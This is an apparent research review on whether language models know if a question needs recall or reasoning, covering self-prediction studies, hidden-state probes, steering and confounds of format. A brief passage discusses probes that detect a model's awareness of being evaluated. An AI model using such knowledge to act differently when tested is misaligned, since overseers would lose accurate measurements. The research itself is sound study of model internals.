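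Looking at right and wrong answers separately is more informative. The published figures imply that Gemini replied "yes" for 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. For Claude, the rates were 84% and 53%. Park and colleagues summarise the gap with a measure called d′, which converts both rates to positions on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other. A score of zero means that a model replied "yes" equally often for questions it got right and questions it got wrong. Gemini scored 0.68, GPT 5.2 0.94 and Claude 0.95.

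Smaller open-weight models scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and higher afterwards. Park and colleagues made copies of a model with small random changes to its weights and tested each copy on both prompts. A copy earned two points for a right answer with a "yes", one point for any answer with a "no", and nothing for a wrong answer with a "yes". They then moved the model's weights towards those of the better copies and repeated the process. This raised d′ for Qwen2.5-3B from 0.29 to 1.02. The training also improved a model's replies about fictional facts it had recently learned, so it probably did more than teach the model which trivia topics are hard.

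In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for a "gut-feeling score" from 0 to 1 and forbade any calculation. On 100 problems involving text, code and images, the scores' AUROC ranged from 0.53 for Gemma 4 to 0.82 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's scores ranked the problems well but were poorly calibrated. The average gap between its stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.47, compared with 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

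These AUROCs are uncertain because the sample was small. The model Trinity had an AUROC of 0.81, but it solved only 4 of the 100 problems. Mixing text, code and images makes the task easier, since a model might do better than chance just by giving lower scores to the kind of problem it finds hardest.

Models often overestimate their chances of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found this in every model they tested, although most models still did better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, except among Claude models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which covers command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

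### Asking for the type

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have asked a model, before it answers, whether a question needs recall or reasoning, and then scored its reply against independent labels or the model's later behaviour.

The closest experiment is by Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They asked four small models whether they needed an external tool for each of 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 TruthfulQA questions. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without one.

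The replies were poor. Cheng and colleagues scored them with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for perfect agreement. On arithmetic, the models scored between 0.07 and 0.23, while probes on the hidden states of most of the same models scored above 0.4. On TruthfulQA, three models scored between −0.04 and 0.19. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, replied "no" to every question, although it had failed at least once on 28% of them.

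This tested whether the model could predict its own success, because a tool was "necessary" if the model was likely to fail without it. The researchers had already settled the question type by offering only a calculator for arithmetic and only a search engine for facts. If they had mixed the questions and offered both tools, the model's choice of tool would have been a prediction of the question type.

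Asking the question also changed what the models did next. Qwen3-8B changed its decision about using the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems when it first had to say whether it needed a tool. It then acted in line with its reply 98% of the time. If a model's label and behaviour agree within one conversation, the model may only be staying consistent with what it wrote. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the two separately, and it found that some models' judgements of whether they needed help did not reliably predict their tool calls.

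### Reading the question or predicting oneself

A model might label every question correctly just by reading it as any other reader would. Judge models already do this for questions that other models will answer. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), Hong and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to add 0.5 to a question's reasoning score if it contains numbers and 0.3 for each calculation it requires. A judge can apply these rules without knowing anything about the model that will answer. The first rule would also move "Who was king of Nepal in 1990?" halfway towards reasoning, although the question needs only recall.

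Readers often disagree, too. For *RouterArena* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 and 18 student volunteers rated 450 questions on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of cognitive skills that starts with remembering. They chose the same level for 54.9% of the questions.

Reading the question may be enough to choose between a search engine and a calculator, but not to predict how a particular model will reach its answer. The model may have memorised the answer to 17 × 24, or it may need thinking tokens to recall who Nepal's tenth king was, an example from Gekhman and colleagues.

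In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour better than an outsider can. They gave a model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence, and asked it to predict a property of the reply it would give, such as the second letter, without writing any reasoning. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common result. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

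They also trained models to predict each other's replies. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8% accuracy after training on the same number of examples. GPT-4o predicted its own replies with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. The advantage each model had in predicting itself was therefore not due to one model being better at prediction in general.

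Binder and colleagues then changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This suggests that the model was using more than a memorised description of itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its reply internally and then reports the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why their models could predict a letter in a short reply but not the sentiment of a film review they would write. It would also mean that the model has to start working out the answer to make the prediction. If so, self-prediction should work better for a fact the model can retrieve at once than for a calculation that takes a page of writing.

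The advantage also depended on what the models had to predict. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user (76.5% against 74.5%).

### A direct test of type prediction

A direct test could use 1,200 questions that vary in whether they need a fact from outside the prompt and whether they need a derivation, with 300 questions for each of the four combinations. Three people would rate each question on both demands without seeing any model's reply. The set should include long recall questions with numbers and short reasoning questions without numbers, to make length and numbers less useful as clues.

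The model would judge each demand in a separate conversation and reply with one word. The researchers would have to enforce that limit, because an instruction alone may not prevent reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop models from writing out their reasoning when asked for only the answer. The most accurate of the 36 models tested gained 2.7 points from reasoning compared with when it was asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points compared with when it was forced to. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models, so the researchers would need to report those models' results separately.

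Four baselines would help interpret the result: always giving the most common label, a classifier using only the question's length and numbers, a classifier using all its words, and another language model's labels. AUROC would measure how well the model's probability of replying "yes" ranks the questions on each demand. Cohen's kappa would show whether the model agrees with the human raters as well as they agree with one another. If one of the model and a baseline was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the 1,200 questions, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a four-percentage-point difference in accuracy.

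A second part would compare the model's labels with its behaviour. In new conversations, the model would answer each question ten times without help, ten times with the relevant facts, and ten times with an outline of the steps. Thinking tokens would be a poor substitute for the outline because they also help with recall. The researchers would then select the questions that the model usually gets wrong without help but right with just one of the two kinds of help, and check whether its label had predicted which kind.

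If the model failed 30% of the questions and exactly one kind of help fixed half of those, 180 questions would remain, enough to measure accuracy to within about seven percentage points. The most useful questions would be those on which two models need different help. The two models' labels for these questions should differ if they are based on self-knowledge, but match if they are based only on reading the question.

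## Reading the type of question from hidden states

A model's hidden states might separate recall questions from reasoning questions even where its replies don't. The most detailed search for such a signal is *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Hong and colleagues looked for one direction in a model's hidden states along which the two types of question differ.

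### The difference of averages

One can treat a hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. Hong and colleagues ran each model on a set of recall questions and a set of reasoning questions. For every question, they saved the hidden state of the last token of the user's turn. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states in each set and subtracted one average from the other:

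r = (average *h* over reasoning questions) − (average *h* over recall questions)

The result is an arrow from the average recall question to the average reasoning question. A new question's score is its position along that arrow. If *m* is the midpoint between the two averages, the score is:

s = r·(h − m) / |r|

Here |r| is the length of the arrow, and the dot works as in the probe formula.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 1) for reasoning questions and (−1, −3) for recall questions. The direction is then (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (0.5, −1). A new question with the hidden state (1.5, 0.5) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1.5), so it scores (3 × 1 + 4 × 1.5) / 5 = 1.8. The reasoning average scores 2.5 and the recall average −2.5, so the new question falls on the reasoning side, with a score fairly close to that of a typical reasoning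 question.

A probe can get its weights from a subtraction between the hidden states of the two types of question, instead of from training. The same subtraction between questions a model gets right and questions it gets wrong gives a probe that predicts success. A trained probe can also use correlations between the numbers in a hidden state, which the subtraction ignores. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 1,024 numbers in each hidden state. On 400 questions from four benchmarks, both methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.75% on held-out questions at their best layers. However, the task was easy enough that a classifier using only the questions' words reached 0.991.

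Hong and colleagues measure the score from zero instead of from the midpoint. In the example, the new question would then score 1.3 and the midpoint −0.5. A question scoring −0.2 would count as recall even though it lies on the reasoning side of the midpoint. The choice of zero point doesn't change how the questions rank, but it affects any claim that depends on whether a score is positive or negative.

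### The models and questions

Hong and colleagues tested four families of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. In each family, they tested a base model, which was trained only to continue text, and a version that its developers had further trained to follow instructions.

The reasoning questions came from GSM8K, MGSM (GSM8K problems translated into ten other languages) and part of MMLU-Pro. The recall questions came from PopQA (questions about particular people, places and works), the humanities part of the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and the rest of MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question from 0 for recall to 1 for reasoning, and Hong and colleagues put those above 0.5 in the reasoning set. Questions from the other four datasets were not scored individually and were labeled according to their dataset.

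The judge's prompt favoured numbers and calculations with higher scores, and it treated the humanities as recall almost by definition, describing a score of 0 as "purely factual recall or the inference of humanities knowledge". One of its worked examples is a law question about whether an injured neighbour can recover damages from the owner of an apartment building. According to the explanation, the question requires multi-step reasoning, but its score is 0.35, which puts it in the recall set. A question like this could score high on Kim and colleagues' application scale. A direction built from these labels may therefore separate the humanities from calculation as much as it separates recall from reasoning.

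To check GPT-4o's scores, three of the researchers rated 100 MMLU-Pro questions using the same instructions. Their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.851, and they agreed closely with one another when the ratings were reduced to two classes (a kappa of 0.88). This shows that people and GPT-4o apply the rules in much the same way, but it doesn't test whether the rules are right, because everyone followed the same ones.

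### What the direction separates

In plots of hidden states from a middle layer of each base model, recall and reasoning questions formed two groups on either side of a straight line. Hong and colleagues did not report an accuracy or AUROC for this separation. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, applied the method to two Qwen3 base models with a similar mix of questions. The direction correctly classified about 93% of the questions for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and more than 84% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

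Hong and colleagues' plots show the same direction separating the sets across languages, subjects and answer formats. For example, reasoning questions about physics and history fell on the same side. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction does not depend on superficial wording. The best support comes from the two parts of MMLU-Pro, since both contain multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark. However, the two parts may still differ in how many numbers they contain. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that such probes can detect a task's format instead.

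The separation was clearest in the middle layers. Hong and colleagues measured it there with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The hidden states for reasoning questions mostly had a positive similarity to the direction, and those for recall questions mostly had a negative one. In every model family except OLMo 2, the pattern across layers was nearly the same before and after instruction training. Hong and colleagues infer that models may acquire the distinction when they first learn from large amounts of text.

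They also tested whether the direction captures degrees of reasoning. Within MMLU-Pro, they compared each question's position along the direction with its GPT-4o score, using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. The correlation was 0.840 for Llama 3 and 0.752 for Mistral.

These figures are weaker evidence for a continuous scale than they seem, because part of the agreement is built in: the same GPT-4o scores determined which questions went into each average. If half the questions scored above 0.5, and the direction sorted the two halves perfectly but ranked the questions within each half at random, the correlation would still be at least 0.75. It would be higher if many questions shared the same score. Hong and colleagues' plot of the individual scores is better evidence, because the typical position rises with the GPT-4o score. A correlation within each half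 would have tested for a scale more directly.

Questions near the boundary might need both recall and reasoning. To test this, Hong and colleagues added two sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval, because a programmer has to remember a language's commands and work out what to do with them. In both models they tried, Llama 3 and Mistral, these problems were close to the boundary.

That fits their explanation, but a position in the middle is ambiguous. A question that needs a lot of both memory and reasoning could land there, and so could one that needs almost none of either, such as a request to repeat a word. Programming problems might also land there because they resemble neither trivia nor school mathematics. One number can't distinguish these cases. Two directions, one for the knowledge a question needs and one for applying it, would at least separate questions that need a lot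 of both from those that need almost none of either.

### Steering along the direction

To see whether the direction affects the model's answers, Hong and colleagues changed the hidden states while the model was working:

h′ = h + α·r

Here α sets the size and sign of the push. In the two-number example, an α of 0.1 adds (0.3, 0.4) to the hidden state and raises the question's score from 1.8 to 2.3. A negative α pushes towards recall. Hong and colleagues applied the push to every token of the question at one layer. They chose α by testing values in steps of 0.05 on separate validation questions.

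They used a positive α for the reasoning datasets and a negative α for the recall datasets. The table gives the base models' accuracy in per cent before and after steering.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, recall part | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
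| C-Eval, humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and stayed the same in the other two. The gains averaged 7.8 points on the two parts of MMLU-Pro and 2.0 points on the other datasets. Tuning α makes losses unlikely, since a value close to zero leaves the model almost unchanged. Hong and colleagues did not compare their direction with a random one tuned in the same way, so some of the smaller gains may be unrelated to recall or reasoning.

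These results also provide little evidence about type prediction, because Hong and colleagues chose the sign of α from the known label. They knew that PopQA was a recall dataset, so they pushed every PopQA question towards recall. An operator with an unlabelled question would first have to predict its type to know which way to push. A fairer test would use the probe's output to set the sign for each question, then compare the accuracy with that of pushing every question the same way.

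Hong and colleagues also tested 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and on which the probe disagreed with the GPT-4o label. When they pushed each question's hidden state towards the side given by its label, accuracy rose from 0 to 21%, or about 39 questions.

In one case, Llama 3 had to find the speed of a sound wave of frequency 4f in air, given that a wave of frequency f travels at speed v. It first reasoned from the formula linking speed, frequency and wavelength, and answered v/4. After a push towards recall, it wrote that the speed doesn't depend on frequency and correctly answered v. Hong and colleagues call the original error "overthinking".

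The improvement looks larger than it is because the researchers selected only questions that Llama 3 had answered wrong, so accuracy started at 0 and could not fall. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model that guessed again would get roughly a tenth of them right. The researchers also left out questions where the probe and the label disagreed but Llama 3 had answered correctly, and the same push might have made some of those answers wrong. If the model had used its own probe to choose the direction of the push, it would have pushed all 184 questions the wrong way, judging by the labels.

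Varying α on the same questions gives stronger evidence that the direction matters. Hong and colleagues did this with GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues' set of 5,000 GSM8K variants), and the recall part of MMLU-Pro. Pushing towards reasoning raised accuracy on both sets of mathematics problems in all four models. Pushing towards recall lowered accuracy on GSM-Symbolic and raised it on the recall part of MMLU-Pro. If the push had simply damaged or improved the model overall, accuracy should have changed in the same way on both kinds of question.

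Pushing towards recall lowered accuracy less on GSM8K than on GSM-Symbolic, and an α of −0.05 slightly raised accuracy on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some GSM8K problems in training and were partly remembering the answers. That is plausible, though the slight rise could also be noise. They did not report how a push towards recall affects the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro. That part has the same multiple-choice format as the recall part, so the result would have shown whether the push helps recall or just helps with multiple-choice questions.

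Steering has had mixed success elsewhere. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists several failures, including concepts that researchers could not steer at any layer and large differences in steering's effect across 36 models. So Hong and colleagues' results for four small base models may not carry over to other models, even where a probe separates recall questions from reasoning questions well.

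### Whether the direction survives further training

Developers often keep training a model after its release, and a direction computed before that training may stop working. Two groups measured this and got very different results.

Xia and colleagues used the direction to guide reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They computed it once, from the last layer, and kept it fixed. For each solution the model wrote, they averaged the hidden states over the whole text and counted the solution as reasoning if the average had a positive score. They then raised the reward for reasoning solutions that differed from the others and lowered it for solutions on the memory side. The 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 83.0% of MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 77.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

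The direction recomputed at the end of training differed from the original by only 5.75 degrees in the smaller model and 4.86 degrees in the larger one. The original direction's accuracy at sorting questions fell from 92.6% to 92.4% in the smaller model and stayed above 84% in the larger one.

Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a third-party version trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, recomputing the direction for each. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions averaged 0.45 across the 28 layers, an angle of about 63 degrees. At the layer where they differed most, it was 0.17, or about 80 degrees. A new probe trained on the second model's hidden states still reached an AUROC of 1.00, so those states still separated the two types of question, but along a different direction.

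The amount of training may explain the difference. Xia and colleagues used a very low learning rate and a penalty that discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point, whereas Nabi had no control over how the other version was trained. Nabi also did not test the old direction on the new model, where it might still sort many questions correctly even though the direction has turned by 63 degrees. Until someone settles this, it is safer to recompute the direction after each round of training, which takes only one pass through the model for each labelled question.

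The direction may also not measure reasoning once a model has begun to write. On AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics competition, Xia and colleagues classified only 40% of the smaller model's solutions as reasoning, even after training designed to raise that share. The share was 60% for the larger model. Small models may rely on memorised patterns for such problems, but the low share may also come from the way it was measured. The researchers computed the direction at the end of the prompt and then applied it to the text of the solutions, where hidden states may differ for other reasons. They also measured from zero instead of from the midpoint, so the dividing line may have been in the wrong place. The 40% is therefore weak evidence about how the model solves the problems, and it is irrelevant to how well the direction sorts questions before the model answers.

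### Switching off recall and reasoning separately

Steering changes a whole hidden state at once. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, instead looked for parts of a model that matter for only one type of question. If recall and reasoning depend on different parts, switching off the parts used for one should harm it without affecting the other.

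The question set had 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. A typical recall question was "What is the capital of France?" Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad. In one, the model was given a few translated sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, and had to translate new ones. It can't have memorised much Chickasaw, so it had to infer the grammar from the examples.

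Fartale and colleagues ran the questions through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and recorded the activity of its layers, attention heads (which move information between tokens) and individual neurons at the last token of each prompt. They identified the parts that responded differently to recall and reasoning questions, then set those parts' activity to zero or replaced it. As a control, they disabled an equal number of randomly chosen parts.

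| Parts disabled | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

This pattern fits two partly separate mechanisms. If only recall had suffered, the recall questions might just have been easier to disrupt, but removing the reasoning parts had the reverse effect, which makes that unlikely. Removing the same number of random parts, as a control, had little effect.

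However, the pattern comes from a small number of questions. If the percentages are shares of all the questions of a type, a fall of 15% is four or five questions out of 30, and a change of 2% is less than one question. Fartale and colleagues also chose the parts using the same questions, so they may have found parts that matter only for these prompts.

The recall and reasoning prompts differed in form as well as type. A Chickasaw puzzle contains a list of sentences in an unfamiliar language, while a question about a capital city is one short line. Of the model's attention heads, 583, or 74%, responded differently to the two types. With so many heads involved, the difference probably reflects the general appearance of the prompts as well as any specialised mechanisms for recall or reasoning. Other reasoning questions were closer in form to the recall questions but didn't clearly need reasoning.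 One stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in, which a model could answer from memory.

Fartale and colleagues also claim that early and middle layers support recall while deeper layers support reasoning, and that this holds for Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral models. However, they describe experiments only on the Qwen model, and their results contradict the claim about depth. The layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those that favoured recall included 19 and 25. Their experiment gives some reason to think that recall and reasoning rely on partly different components in one model, but not that these components are separated by depth.

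## Testing whether a probe reads the demand or the wording

If every recall question comes from TriviaQA and every reasoning question from GSM8K, a probe trained on them could score perfectly just by learning that GSM8K questions are several sentences long and full of quantities. Question type and source are then confounded, meaning they always vary together, so the probe's accuracy can't show which one it detects. Even a direction that works across datasets and languages, like Hong and colleagues', may depend on such differences, because mathematics problems contain numbers in every language.

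In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built probes using 5,000 reasoning questions from HotpotQA, whose questions link several facts, and 5,000 recall questions from TriviaQA. They chose two sets of general-knowledge questions to keep the format similar. The probe correctly labelled 87.6% of held-out questions for Gemma-2-2B and 76.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. But when they traced what contributed to the probe's score in Gemma, they found an early feature that was present for reasoning questions and absent for recall questions. It responded to phrases such as "formal or casual", so it detects how a choice is phrased rather than whether a question needs reasoning.

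The labels are also doubtful. One of Palit and colleagues' examples of a reasoning question asks which earlier film by the director of *Spirited Away* features a young witch. The prompt names neither the director nor the earlier film, so by the definition used here it is a recall question that needs two facts.

### Removing the source

Sahoo and colleagues studied this confound using Qwen3-14B with thinking switched off. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, each representing one kind of reasoning: LogiQA for deduction (drawing conclusions that must follow), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from observations), and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because the two sets of labels were identical.

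Every prompt used the same template and ended in the same words, so any difference between prompts had to come from the questions and their answer options. αNLI has two options per question and the other benchmarks have four, but the probe's accuracy stayed nearly perfect when Sahoo and colleagues compared only the two four-option benchmarks. Vocabulary, topic and style were evidently enough for the probe to tell the benchmarks apart.

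They then used regression to predict each hidden state from the question's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted this prediction from the hidden state and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

That conclusion doesn't follow. A regression on source can predict the average hidden state for each benchmark, and subtracting its predictions leaves all three benchmarks with almost the same average. Suppose one number in the hidden state were 10 for every LogiQA question and 0 for all the others. After the subtraction it would be about 0 for every question, and the probe would fall to chance even though the model had represented deduction perfectly. Because source and label coincided exactly, removing one had to remove the other.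 The result shows only that this dataset can't distinguish a signal of reasoning type from a signal of source.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may remove real signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave this for future work. That wouldn't show whether the probe detects the demand or the wording either, because the benchmarks would still differ in vocabulary and topic.

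Their argument about label quality is better. ARC questions may involve several kinds of reasoning, so a probe that detected the kind each question requires should sometimes give a different answer from the benchmark's label. This probe matched the labels perfectly, which suggests that it relied on which benchmark each question came from. The model may still encode the type of reasoning, since the probe could have matched the labels without using that information. The experiment also provides little evidence about recall, because all three benchmarks were used as tests of reasoning.

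Sahoo and colleagues also tried steering the model on at most 15 questions it had answered wrongly. Pushing the hidden states from one kind of reasoning towards another corrected 40.0% of the answers, and pushing equally hard in random directions corrected 31.7% on average. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286.

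With 15 questions, the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is about one answer. Even if the chosen direction had beaten all 20 random ones, the p-value would have been 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. So the experiment found no effect of the direction, but it was too small to rule one out. The random pushes alone corrected nearly a third of the wrong answers, and Hong and colleagues' steering experiment on wrong answers did not include random pushes for comparison.

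### A shared ending and a template swap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared recall with reasoning in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. They sorted 24 benchmarks into 8 where most questions demand knowledge and 16 where most demand reasoning. They then ran the bare questions through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured the sparsity of the hidden state at the last token, meaning the share of its numbers within 0.01 of zero.

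In the lowest layers, sparsity varied considerably between benchmarks, but not according to whether they tested knowledge or reasoning. LogiQA (reasoning) and TruthfulQA (knowledge) were both among the highest, and the mathematics benchmarks were in the middle. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for prompt length, the order barely changed (its rank correlation with the original was 0.92). They then added the word "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, so that the last token was always the same. Sparsity became more similar across benchmarks, and the correlation with the original order fell to 0.37. Much of the original pattern had therefore come from how each benchmark's questions ended.

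Sparsity in these layers did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks before the change (p = 0.19) or after it (p = 0.21). However, a comparison of 8 benchmarks with 16 could miss a modest difference. Sparsity also reduces a whole hidden state to one number, while a probe can weight thousands of numbers separately. Sahoo and colleagues' probe scored 100% on prompts with identical endings, so a probe can still use other clues when prompts share an ending.

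Another of Wang and colleagues' findings held up better. They trained probes to predict which answer option was correct from the hidden state before the model generated anything. They used two knowledge benchmarks, SciQ and BioMixQA (biomedical questions), and two reasoning benchmarks, LogiQA and MathQA. At first each pair of benchmarks had its own template, and only the reasoning template mentioned a thinking process. To separate the effect of the template from that of the task, they ran all four benchmarks with both templates. Averaged over three models, the probes' best accuracy was higher on the knowledge benchmarks than on the reasoning benchmarks with either template.

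The gap varies a lot. The table shows how far the probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exceeded a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter, with each benchmark in its original template. The last column gives the model's own accuracy with a standard prompt.

| Benchmark | Type | Probe's gain over the baseline | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 points | 94.7% |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 points | 39.9% |
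| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 points | not compared here |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 points | 38.6% |

SciQ accounts for most of the difference, and BioMixQA is close to LogiQA. This may be because a probe can hardly find the correct option if the model doesn't yet favour it. On MathQA, the model's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 83.3% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the model could work out many answers that it probably didn't have at the end of the prompt.

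The template swap therefore supports the limited conclusion that a model often has a recalled answer before it starts writing, but less often has a calculated one. This difference doesn't show that the model predicts the question type, because a probe would also fail to find the answer to a recall question that the model can't answer.

### Separating format from label

The best way to deal with the confound is to collect questions in which format and label vary independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for a different label, whether a prompt comes from a test or from an ordinary user. Probes for this label are usually trained on benchmark questions and chat logs, which differ in format. Devbunova had a model rewrite users' requests as benchmark-style questions, and a probe trained in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 94.5%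 of them as tests. Prompt length could not explain this, because the probe's training sets were matched for length. Giving the requests a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

Devbunova then trained a probe on tests and users' requests in both formats, and the error rate on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. A probe that relied only on format could not have reached that error rate. But the users' requests in both formats came from ShareGPT, a collection of chat logs, while the tests came from other datasets. The new probe may therefore have learned to recognise ShareGPT's content. Only a test on an unfamiliar dataset could rule this out.

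*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closest to applying such controls to recall and reasoning. The study labelled requests by whether an assistant only has to retrieve something ("Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?") or also has to process it, for example by adding up stamps in several books. Its retrieval category is broader than recall because it includes copying a value from the prompt and looking one up online.

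Half of Choo and colleagues' 1,600 training requests came from a set that GPT-5-mini wrote in families of eight. Each family shared a scenario and contained four requests of each type, so the topic didn't reveal the label. The 920 test requests included 400 from subject areas kept out of the training families and 200 based on other benchmarks. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B labelled 97.3% of the test requests correctly. When the researchers gave the model four labelled examples and asked it to classify the requests itself, it got 88.8% right. Prompting the model this way is close to asking it whether a question needs recall or reasoning, although the categories aren't quite the same.

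Choo and colleagues also wrote 70 requests whose wording suggested the wrong one of the two labels. The probe labeled 47 of them correctly (67.1%), down from 97.3% on the main test. Two classifiers that used only words and fragments of text scored 44.3%, and one that used another model's sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) scored 55.7%, or 39 requests. The probe evidently used more than individual words, but it beat the embedding classifier by only eight requests, and its accuracy on the main test depended partly on helpful wording. Choo and colleagues note that they wrote the requests in each family separately instead of editing one to make another, so differences in style may remain.

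### A test with matched pairs

A stricter test would use pairs of questions that differ in what they demand but little else. Fartale and colleagues tried to build such pairs from shared facts, and they describe their prompts as equal in length. But "What is the capital of France?" has 6 words, while its partner about the continent has 17 and begins with "If", so a probe could tell the two apart by length alone.

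In each pair below, both versions have the same number of words and the same answer.

| Recall version | Reasoning version | Answer to both |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn is smaller than Jupiter. Which of the two is denser? | Saturn is smaller than Jupiter. Which of the two is larger? | Jupiter |
| Sydney Opera House opened in October, many years after the Harbour Bridge. In which year did the bridge open? | Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, 41 years after the Harbour Bridge. In which year did the bridge open? | 1932 |
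| Everest is higher than K2, and K2 is higher than Kangchenjunga. Which of them was first climbed in 1954? | Everest is higher than K2, and K2 is higher than Kangchenjunga. Which of them is neither highest nor lowest? | K2 |
| Haydn was born in 1732 and Mozart in 1756. Who died later? | Haydn was born in 1732 and Mozart in 1756. Who was older? | Haydn |

Because the recall and reasoning versions share an answer, a probe cannot identify the question type from an answer that the model already favours. It also cannot use years written in digits, since they appear in two of the recall versions and two of the reasoning versions.

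Individual words such as "denser" could still reveal the question type. Changing the opening sentence as well can prevent this. After "Haydn died in 1809 and Mozart in 1791", the question "Who died later?" needs reasoning and "Who was older?" needs recall, the reverse of the table. A classifier that only adds up a weight for each word would rate the same question as more likely to need reasoning after both openings, so it would get one pair right and the other wrong.

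A full test might use 400 pairs, with both versions of each pair in the same set, either training or test. The main measure would be how often the probe gives the reasoning version the higher reasoning score. Guessing would give 50%, and if all 400 pairs were used for testing, the result would be uncertain by about five percentage points. Researchers should report results separately for pairs that the model answers correctly in both versions, because the probe might otherwise succeed by detecting that the recall version is harder.

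All questions should share one template within a run, and the researchers should repeat the run with several templates. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows why one template isn't enough. Noël studied probes that detect whether a model recognises a test, and built directions from identical task text in 36 combinations of framing. Directions built with the same framing from different tasks were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.9995), but those built with different framings had an average similarity of only 0.37.

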